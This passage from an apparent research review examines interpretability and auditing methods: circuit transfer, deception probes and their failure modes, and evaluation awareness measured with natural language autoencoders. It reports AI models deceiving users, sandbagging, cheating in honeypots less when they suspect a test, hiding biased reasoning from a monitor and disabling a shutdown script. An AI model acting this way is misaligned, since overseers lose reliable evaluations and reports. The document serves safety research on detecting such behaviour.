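| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed prompts did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, because nearly all its connections were also in the single-task circuits. About 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A circuit's high score on a mixed dataset therefore can't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of it.

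Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts. They counted a transfer as successful if one variant's circuit did about as well on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit, allowing for noise in the test set. The table shows the results for 136 comparisons across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

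| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, and some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5, a circuit found using questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. An auditor who tested only short lists would have missed this drop.

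But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects one task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways. The noise estimate also covers only the choice of test prompts. A second search on new prompts for the same variant might have found a somewhat different circuit, which is why Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search.

### Where the two studies agree

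The two 2026 studies agree on copying, the kind of task they share, although they seem to contradict each other overall. In Rai and colleagues' copying tests, all nine pairs transferred both ways. Nearly all the failures they found came from tasks in which they had changed the structure of the prompt, such as the number of people or the position of the item in question. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. A model could plausibly copy rare and common words in the same way but use different mechanisms to find the first and eighth items in a list.

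Both studies also suggest that comparing the connections in two circuits is a poor way to predict whether they will transfer. In the second study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that didn't transfer either way. An auditor should therefore run a circuit on the new data instead of checking how closely it resembles another circuit.

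One-way transfer is harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The model may also have a single mechanism that one search found less of, as happened with common words in the copying task. The direct test, which copies internal states between prompts, could help distinguish these cases, but Bayat Makou and colleagues used it only on the copying task.

### Separating the mechanisms in a dataset

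A mixture of mechanisms is particularly dangerous when one of them is rare. Suppose that a connection has a score of 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has a score of 0.05 on every prompt. Their averages are

0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and 0.05,

so a search that keeps the highest averages will prefer the second connection, even though the first is essential on the rare prompts. In an audit, these could be the prompts that trigger a dangerous behaviour.

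Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They record which connections have the largest effects on each prompt, group prompts with similar records, and find a circuit for each group. This method separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixtures they tried, but it was less reliable at separating variants of the same task. For the seven pairs of variants that had not transferred in either direction, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups. But only four of the seven produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and random groups gave a similar division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

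The team had also specified how many groups the method should make within each task, which an auditor looking for an unknown mechanism couldn't do. For now, the groups are best used to choose further tests. If one small group of prompts relies on unusual connections, an auditor can write more prompts like them and see what the model does.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

If a circuit depends too much on the prompts used to find it, researchers can look for the parts that don't. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits* by repeating the search on many random subsets of a dataset. They delete each example with probability *q*, run any existing search method on what remains, and record which components it selects. The certified circuit includes a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and excludes it if it is absent from more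 than a share τ of them. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the decisions hold for any dataset that differs by up to

*r* = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln *q*

edits, rounded down. The formula follows from a short argument. The chance that a random subset contains none of *r* edited examples is *q*ʳ, and on such subsets the edits make no difference. The share of circuits that include the component can therefore change by at most 1 − *q*ʳ. If it starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as

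τ − (1 − *q*ʳ) ≥ 0.5,

which rearranges to the formula. The edits therefore can't reverse the majority, although they could reduce it to less than τ.

For example, if *q* is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, then

ln 0.55 / ln 0.9 ≈ 5.7,

so the guarantee covers five edits. Each search would then use only about 20 examples from a dataset of 200. To cover 50 edits with the same τ, *q* would have to be about 0.988, which leaves two or three examples per search. The guarantee is therefore useful against a few unrepresentative examples, but it doesn't extend to a new population of inputs.

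In a separate test, Anani and colleagues ran the circuits on new populations, using image classifiers and GPT-2 small. On shifted collections of images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, they used up to 80% fewer connections without losing accuracy. These figures are best cases, but they suggest that unstable components often reflect accidental features of the data. In one example, the ordinary circuit for recognising crocodiles included a neuron for birds that was absent from the certified one.

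Stability and transfer are different properties. If nearly every crocodile in the dataset is in water, a neuron that detects water could appear in nearly every search and be certified as stable, even though it may not help the model recognize a crocodile on land. A circuit can also be unstable and transfer well. Anani and colleagues argue that a circuit that changes when its dataset is slightly edited can't be expected to work on shifted data. But in the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same words, and each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' test prompts as on its own.

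For an auditor, the components on which the method makes no decision may be the most interesting. Suppose that two of 200 examples need a certain component, and a search selects it whenever at least one of them is present. With *q* at 0.9, this happens in

1 − 0.9² = 19%

of searches. The component is then absent from 81% of the circuits, which is too few to certify it as out when τ is 0.95, so it goes on the undecided list. Some components on that list will be noise, but others may belong to a rare mechanism that the final circuit omits.

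### Features from sparse autoencoders

Features have an additional problem, because a sparse autoencoder's training data determines which features it learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a chat model's activations, using web text for some and chat logs for others. They then tried to reconstruct a direction in the activations that affects whether the model refuses a request. The autoencoders trained on chats did this more accurately and with fewer features. An auditor with only the web-text version could have concluded that the model has no simple feature for refusal, when the web text contained too few refusals for the autoencoder to learn one.

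In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes that read autoencoder features with plain linear probes on activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The plain probes did better on data unlike the training data, and training the autoencoders on chats narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap would make sense if autoencoders discard some of the information that a plain probe could use. But plain probes can also do worse when the data changes. Tatsat and Shater's risk probes, for example, did much worse on runs with different tools, whether or not the probes used autoencoder features.

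A feature's meaning can also change with the data, as the BERT illusion showed for neurons. Gao and colleagues checked the components of their string-closing circuit across all the pretraining data and found that some kept the same meaning and others didn't. Their models were designed to be easy to interpret, so this check is probably even more necessary in an ordinary model.

Researchers know less about whether circuits made of features hold on new data. Such circuits might avoid some of the confusion caused by attention heads that have several functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call it an open question whether different searches would still find different feature circuits for the same behaviour.

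### Experiments that would settle the question

The two 2026 studies could be combined fairly easily. A team would take the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer, repeat each search several times, and test only the selected connections, using the same replacement values throughout. It would then copy internal states between prompts from the two variants in each pair. If the model still gives the answers that the copied states should produce, the variants probably share a mechanism and the circuits were incomplete. If it doesn't, but the same procedure works between prompts of the same variant, the mechanisms probably differ.

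That would answer the question only for simple tasks, most of which end in a single word. Safety claims concern behaviours such as refusal and deception, which a model can carry out in many ways over a long answer. To test these claims, researchers would need to find circuits and features on one kind of data, such as direct requests, and write down predictions in advance for several other kinds, such as role-play, other languages and long conversations. Some of the predictions should be of failure, as they were for long lists in Python. For features, researchers should also train several autoencoders on different text but on the same layer of the same model, to tell whether a missing feature is missing from the model or only from the autoencoder.

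## Do labelled examples of deception stand in for real deception?

A deception detector's error rates depend on labels that record whether a model gave a false answer in order to deceive someone. That is much harder to check than whether GPT-2 named the right person in a sentence about a gift, which anyone can see. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they need. Chughtai had also co-written the best-known study of deception probes, so the paper partly criticises his own work.

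The concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might hide its abilities in a safety test so that the developer will release it. To measure how often a detector misses such cases, researchers need some confirmed cases. Confirming one requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, but a transcript shows only what the model did. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so several combinations can explain the same false answer.

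### How a label can be wrong

A model that gives a false answer may be acting out of learned habit rather than trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining makes its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned a habit. The same is probably true of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

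A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsh description. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit, but say that only further experiments could settle the question. They have the same doubt about the sleeper agents. A detector that catches habitual deception might miss planned deception, since nobody has shown that the two look alike inside a model.

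Some examples labelled as deception may also be role-play. MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, casts the model in one scenario as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing a character's lies, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They raise a similar objection to a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha and can lie to its boss about insider trading.

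Sometimes the model may just be following instructions. In an early version of another test, the prompt warned that a correct answer to a biology question would help the user build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This admission suggests that the model wasn't trying to deceive the user, though it might have been trying and failed to suppress the explanation.

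A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief with a neutral question, then treat any answer that contradicts it in another context as a lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. When they told it to stop role-playing, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request made it identify as Gemini again. The first prompt therefore seems to have changed the model's belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

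Even when the facts are clear, a label may be based on the wrong statement. In one MASK scenario about a church with a rodent infestation, the model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, then invented reassuring details, such as a contract with a pest control service. Because MASK checked only the admission, it recorded no lie.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better labels or manage without them, and think none is enough by itself. The simplest is to look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. A strategic deceiver will often have to state one, especially if someone questions it afterwards. But researchers still need to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of dialogue in a story counts as a falsehood.

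Researchers could also label examples as deceptive or honest based on the model's written reasoning, because current models usually write out a plan before any complicated deception. Deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning would then be labelled honest. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising talk of deception, and researchers would not learn how it performs on a future model that plans without writing the plan down.

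Training a model to lie, or to hold a particular belief, gives researchers more control. But training on lies may produce only a reflex to say false things, and training on documents that state an invented fact works only for some facts. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm that the model holds it by asking the model. It may help to choose a belief that also affects the model's behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender.

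Agents can provide better evidence of deception because their actions may contradict what they say. But real incidents tend to have many possible explanations, such as confusion, which led Gemini to disable a shutdown script.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can show this without clear examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

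### Apollo's probes

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then inserted a true fact as the model's answer and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The model wrote none of the answers, and even those that followed the deceptive instruction were true.

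The probe nevertheless achieved AUROCs between 96% and 99.9% on much richer scenarios, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that it responds partly to whether a scenario is about deception. Later work found that such probes also flag fiction and role-play.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with the same two instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 68.9%. It was 98.4% on a dataset in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 51.8% on deliberate underperformance and 37.4% on a part of MASK about well-known facts. The change of model may explain some of the difference from Apollo's results.

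One of the false alarms came from a MASK scenario in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A second probe, whose training instructions described an outright lie, correctly rated it honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

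The wording of the instructions mattered far more than any other factor tested. Across 2,000 probes, it explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 72.1%. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 79.7%, but that figure is optimistic because the pairs were chosen using the test results. For nine of the ten test datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 99.3% on the rest. An auditor should therefore expect a nearly perfect score on data like the training data, even from a probe that would fail elsewhere.

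### When two properties always coincide

In Apollo's training data, an instruction to deceive could stand for an intention to deceive, a scenario about deception, or only the words of the prompt. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls it perfect aliasing when two properties agree on every training example, and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes from trial to trial.

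| User | True value | Prescribed answer | Letters for 0 and 1 | Prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | L, K | K |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K, L | L |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L, K | L |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | K, L | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L, K | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | L, K | K |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on these trials to detect the true value therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, and no score on ally trials can show which of the two it detects. The changing code does separate the answer from the letter, because the same answer sometimes requires K and sometimes L.

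Adding rivals separates the true value from the prescribed answer, since the two are then opposites. Because swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative case,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true value.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of only 0.6% for the true value on rival trials, but 99.4% for the prescribed answer. The true value was still in the activations, since a new probe trained on both kinds of trial detected it with an AUROC of 100%. A developer who saw only the 0.6% result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

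A second experiment shows that a probe with a perfect validation score can still fail when the model is told to lie. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various instructions to lie to rivals and compared two probes, each trained under a different instruction. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 8.0% for the true value and the other had 98.6%.

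The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only have found a copy of the prompt in the activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the one that failed, which could account for part of the improvement. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 50% doesn't prove that the truth is missing, not that aliasing caused the 37.4% on MASK. The most serious limitation for an auditor is that the remedy requires labelled rival trials, in which someone already knows that the prescribed answer is false.

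### Instructions to lie and actual lies

For probes trained on instructions, Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "told to lie" matches the label "lied". With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, and a model that always gives an answer, the agreement is

½ × [(1 − lie rate under the honest instruction) + lie rate under the deceptive instruction].

If the model always obeys, the agreement is 100%, and no test on those data can distinguish the two labels. Disobedient models are therefore useful. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The models gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases with an instruction to lie. If we take 35% as typical and assume no lies under the honest instruction, the agreement is

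½ × (1 + 0.65) = 82.5%,

which leaves 17.5% of cases to separate the labels. The table shows the probe's AUROC when Kumar split the test set in this way.

| Model | Model lied as instructed | Model answered correctly despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The probe was equally good at flagging answers that contained no lie, so it evidently detected something connected with the instruction. Kumar notes that this could still be an intention to deceive. A model that is wrong about a fact might state the truth while trying to lie. But simple recognition of the prompt would explain the results at least as well. An auditor who can read the prompt gains little from such a probe, and needs a detector most when a model deceives people without being told to.

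Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes transfer between the two kinds of deception. Some prompts instructed Llama 3.1 70B to deceive the user about a fact, and others only gave it an incentive to, so that any deception was spontaneous. On the incentive-only prompts, the best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 91.8%, compared with 98.1% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed deception was nearly perfect, at 99.9%. A probe that also had to identify the type of deception did much worse. After training on instructed deception, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

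This suggests auditors should prefer examples without instructions when they can get them, though the evidence comes from one model. Another language model labelled those examples, and a person who rated 120 responses agreed with its labels 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission. The scenarios were artificial, so the incentive may have prompted the tested model to role-play.

### Changes of style

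Style can also coincide with deception, if instructions to lie make a model write a little differently. Kumar used system prompts to vary the style of honest and deceptive answers, and tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. On plain answers, the AUROC was at least 99.8% for every model. Averaged over the eight styles, it fell to 65.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 75.9% for the 4-billion model, 60.9% for the 12-billion model and 48.5%, about chance, for the 27-billion model.

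Kumar then added four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 97.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 98.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data, but the two experiments on the largest model used different layers. The table separates the effect of the layer from the effect of the extra training data.

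| New style | Layer 27, plain training data | Layer 34, plain training data | Layer 34, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 53.4% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Childlike | 44.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Slang | 47.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Sarcastic | 48.9% | 79.3% | 93.2% |
| Average | 48.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, before any new styles were added to the probe's training data. Adding the styles still helped, particularly with sarcasm, but a developer might have avoided most of the collapse by choosing a better layer. Plain examples couldn't have guided that choice, because probes at both layers scored almost perfectly on them. Varied examples are therefore useful for selecting a probe as well as training it.

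Every deceptive answer in this experiment still followed an instruction to lie. The improved probe may only be detecting that instruction in more styles, as Kumar acknowledges.

### Contexts that would separate the explanations

An auditor can use the same approach that separated truth from the prescribed answer to test for other properties a deception probe may have learned. For each property, the auditor needs cases where it is present without deception, or absent when the model deceives.

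| What the probe may detect | Cases that would separate it from deception |
|---|---|
| An instruction to lie | True answers despite the instruction, and lies without one |
| A scenario about deception | Honest answers in the same scenario, as in the Boeing example |
| Fiction or role-play | Stories that a user openly asked for |
| A style of writing | Honest and deceptive answers in each style |
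| A learned reflex | The usual cue, but with a listener who already knows the truth |

Some of these cases are easy to collect. Asking for a story, for example, requires no theory of what the model believes. Lies that the model wasn't instructed to tell are much harder to collect, because someone has to establish that the model knew its statement was false. The last row requires a series of related experiments for each behaviour, like those with the dog and its sceptical owner. Even a test with all five kinds of case would cover only the alternatives that somebody had thought of.

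### Wider training data and known beliefs

Hollinsworth and colleagues respond to this criticism by targeting known falsehoods and training on FIBS, their large and varied collection. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model says it when researchers remove the pressure to lie and change as little else as possible.
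- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

The collection's follow-up questions also prevent a probe from relying on the word "yes", which is sometimes the true reply and sometimes the false one. The strongest support for the approach is the hidden-goal test, in which the best probe distinguished a lie from an honest denial with the same wording.

This result is progress on two of the problems, since neither the wording of a denial nor an instruction to lie can explain it. The evidence about what the model believes is weaker. Removing the pressure to lie may also change the model's beliefs, as the Qwen experiment suggests. Successful training doesn't guarantee that a model holds a belief in every later context, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that one of their own models doesn't. They also don't try to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true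 but misleading. A strategic deceiver could use such statements to avoid the detector, unless a follow-up question forced it to lie.

Nobody yet has a set of clear cases of strategic deception on which to measure a miss rate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found more evidence on strategic deception than on any other property it reviewed, but in most of the studies, researchers told the model to deceive or strongly guided it to. Recent incidents may provide better material. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to agents that tried to mislead people while seemingly aware that their overseers would object. To label such a case with confidence, investigators would have to rerun it, varying what the agent knew and what it stood to gain.

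Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one has the detector. If the detector is useless, that player should win about half the time. If that player's true win rate is 55%, about 780 games would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The detector might succeed by recognising a player's role instead of a lie, so researchers would have to repeat the test in games with different rules. They would also need to bar players from reading each other's private reasoning, because that reasoning would probably reveal lies without any detector.

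## Can test inputs match real use?

Researchers designed the scenarios that produced almost all the deceptive answers in those experiments, and a model may detect that. A finding about a probe or circuit that holds on test transcripts might hold only for inputs the model treats as tests. An auditor could avoid this problem by checking findings on real traffic, but auditors from outside the company often can't get any, and often can't read the model's activations.

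### What models do when they recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. The Decoder reported that in 2025 researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, to see whether the models could tell the two apart. *WARP*, a later study of safety benchmarks for web-browsing agents, measured how evaluation awareness affects results. Its team asked six leading models what the runs on four benchmarks were for, and the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. Adding an explicit sign of an evaluation cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 percentage points, while adding unrelated text of the same length did not.

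In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated in a honeypot, a test that offers a temptation to cheat. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw. An auditor who relied on honeypots would have overestimated its honesty. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

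OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models' behavior in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to a press report, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and matched the test cases only approximately.

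A model's belief about the purpose of a test mattered more than whether it noticed the test. According to Infobae, runs in which the model guessed the right purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its inputs, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. These figures show only a correlation, but in an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or the wrong purpose changed the success rate substantially in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

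The results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned behaviour and so also hinted at a purpose. Either way, an auditor can't use a fixed safety margin to correct for a model recognising a test, since a test can make a model look better or worse than it is in use.

### How recognition can distort a finding

Developers have plenty of real harmless traffic but usually have to construct the harmful cases, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes. A detector can then score well by recognising tests. Suppose that a model represents the thought of being in a test in 70% of test runs and 14% of real ones, which is within the ranges for stated recognition in OpenAI's models. If all the harmful cases come from tests and all the harmless ones from real use, a probe that detects only this thought has an AUROC of

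(1 + 0.70 − 0.14) / 2 = 78%.

It would be useless against a model that did harm without suspecting a test. Harmless test cases are easy to make, and adding them to the comparison would expose the mistake.

Interventions can mislead in the same way. If a model misbehaves more when researchers switch off a feature, they might conclude that the feature represents honesty, when it may only represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's and Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

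### How a natural language autoencoder works

To rule out such mistakes, an auditor needs to know when a model suspects a test. Its written reasoning reveals only the suspicions it states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an Anthropic tool that may reveal some of the others. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites each activation as a passage of text instead of a list of features. It has two parts:

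1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives a single activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only the description and produces an approximation *ĥ*.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover *h*. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

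1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and *h̄*, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can get a high score on this measure without being true or even readable. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave readable descriptions and a score of 0.3 to 0.4. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they also paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

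### How the team checked its readings

In several cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed an NLA reading with a method that did not depend on the NLA. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The team then traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the reported answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and the early answer influenced the report more than the tool's result did.

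In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The team also tested whether the descriptions were causally connected to the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. Replacing the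 activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description was therefore relevant to what the model wrote, but incomplete.

Descriptions also contain false statements. The team had another model compare them with the text the NLA was applied to, and found a substantial error rate that did not fall with training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. But these checks cover only statements about the text. An auditor cannot directly check whether a model suspected it was being tested, and so has to assume that the same patterns hold for claims about the model's thoughts.

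The choice of inputs limits this tool too. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The team measured the error rate on pretraining-like text, such as a passage on Korean historical records. Auditors apply the tool to the model's own conversations and agent runs, where the error rate could be higher or lower. For the open models, the team used chat data for half of the later training, and it would be sensible to do the same for an auditor's version.

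### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by having the NLA describe the activation at each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 sampled descriptions.

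They applied this to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of ability. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run of this scenario, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

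The 5% threshold is based on transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from real use, so the figure of 10 of 16 is approximate.

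The method can also miss recognition. If signs of it appear at 1% of the tokens in a response, the chance that 50 random tokens include none of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Sampling may partly explain why, in the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected the model's suspicion less often than the model stated it. The sampled tokens were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions also didn't mention the suspicion at tokens right next to the statement, which sampling can't explain.

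Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the team tested whether the measure rose and fell when the belief should. The measure was higher on evaluations than on real traffic. Adding a vector that represents being tested raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning an exam question about a compound into a chemist's request for help. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

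The rewriting test seems more convincing to me than the added-vector test. The team added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may just have described that vector. The rewriting test still leaves some doubt, because the grader counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question" as awareness, and a model could represent an exam's style without believing that someone was testing it.

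Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, and they recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. They also warn that the verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. A hidden trigger might be one example. At about 500 tokens for each activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token run would take 5 million tokens of output, so the tool is better suited to examining selected transcripts than to monitoring live traffic.

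### What the companies' safety reports rely on

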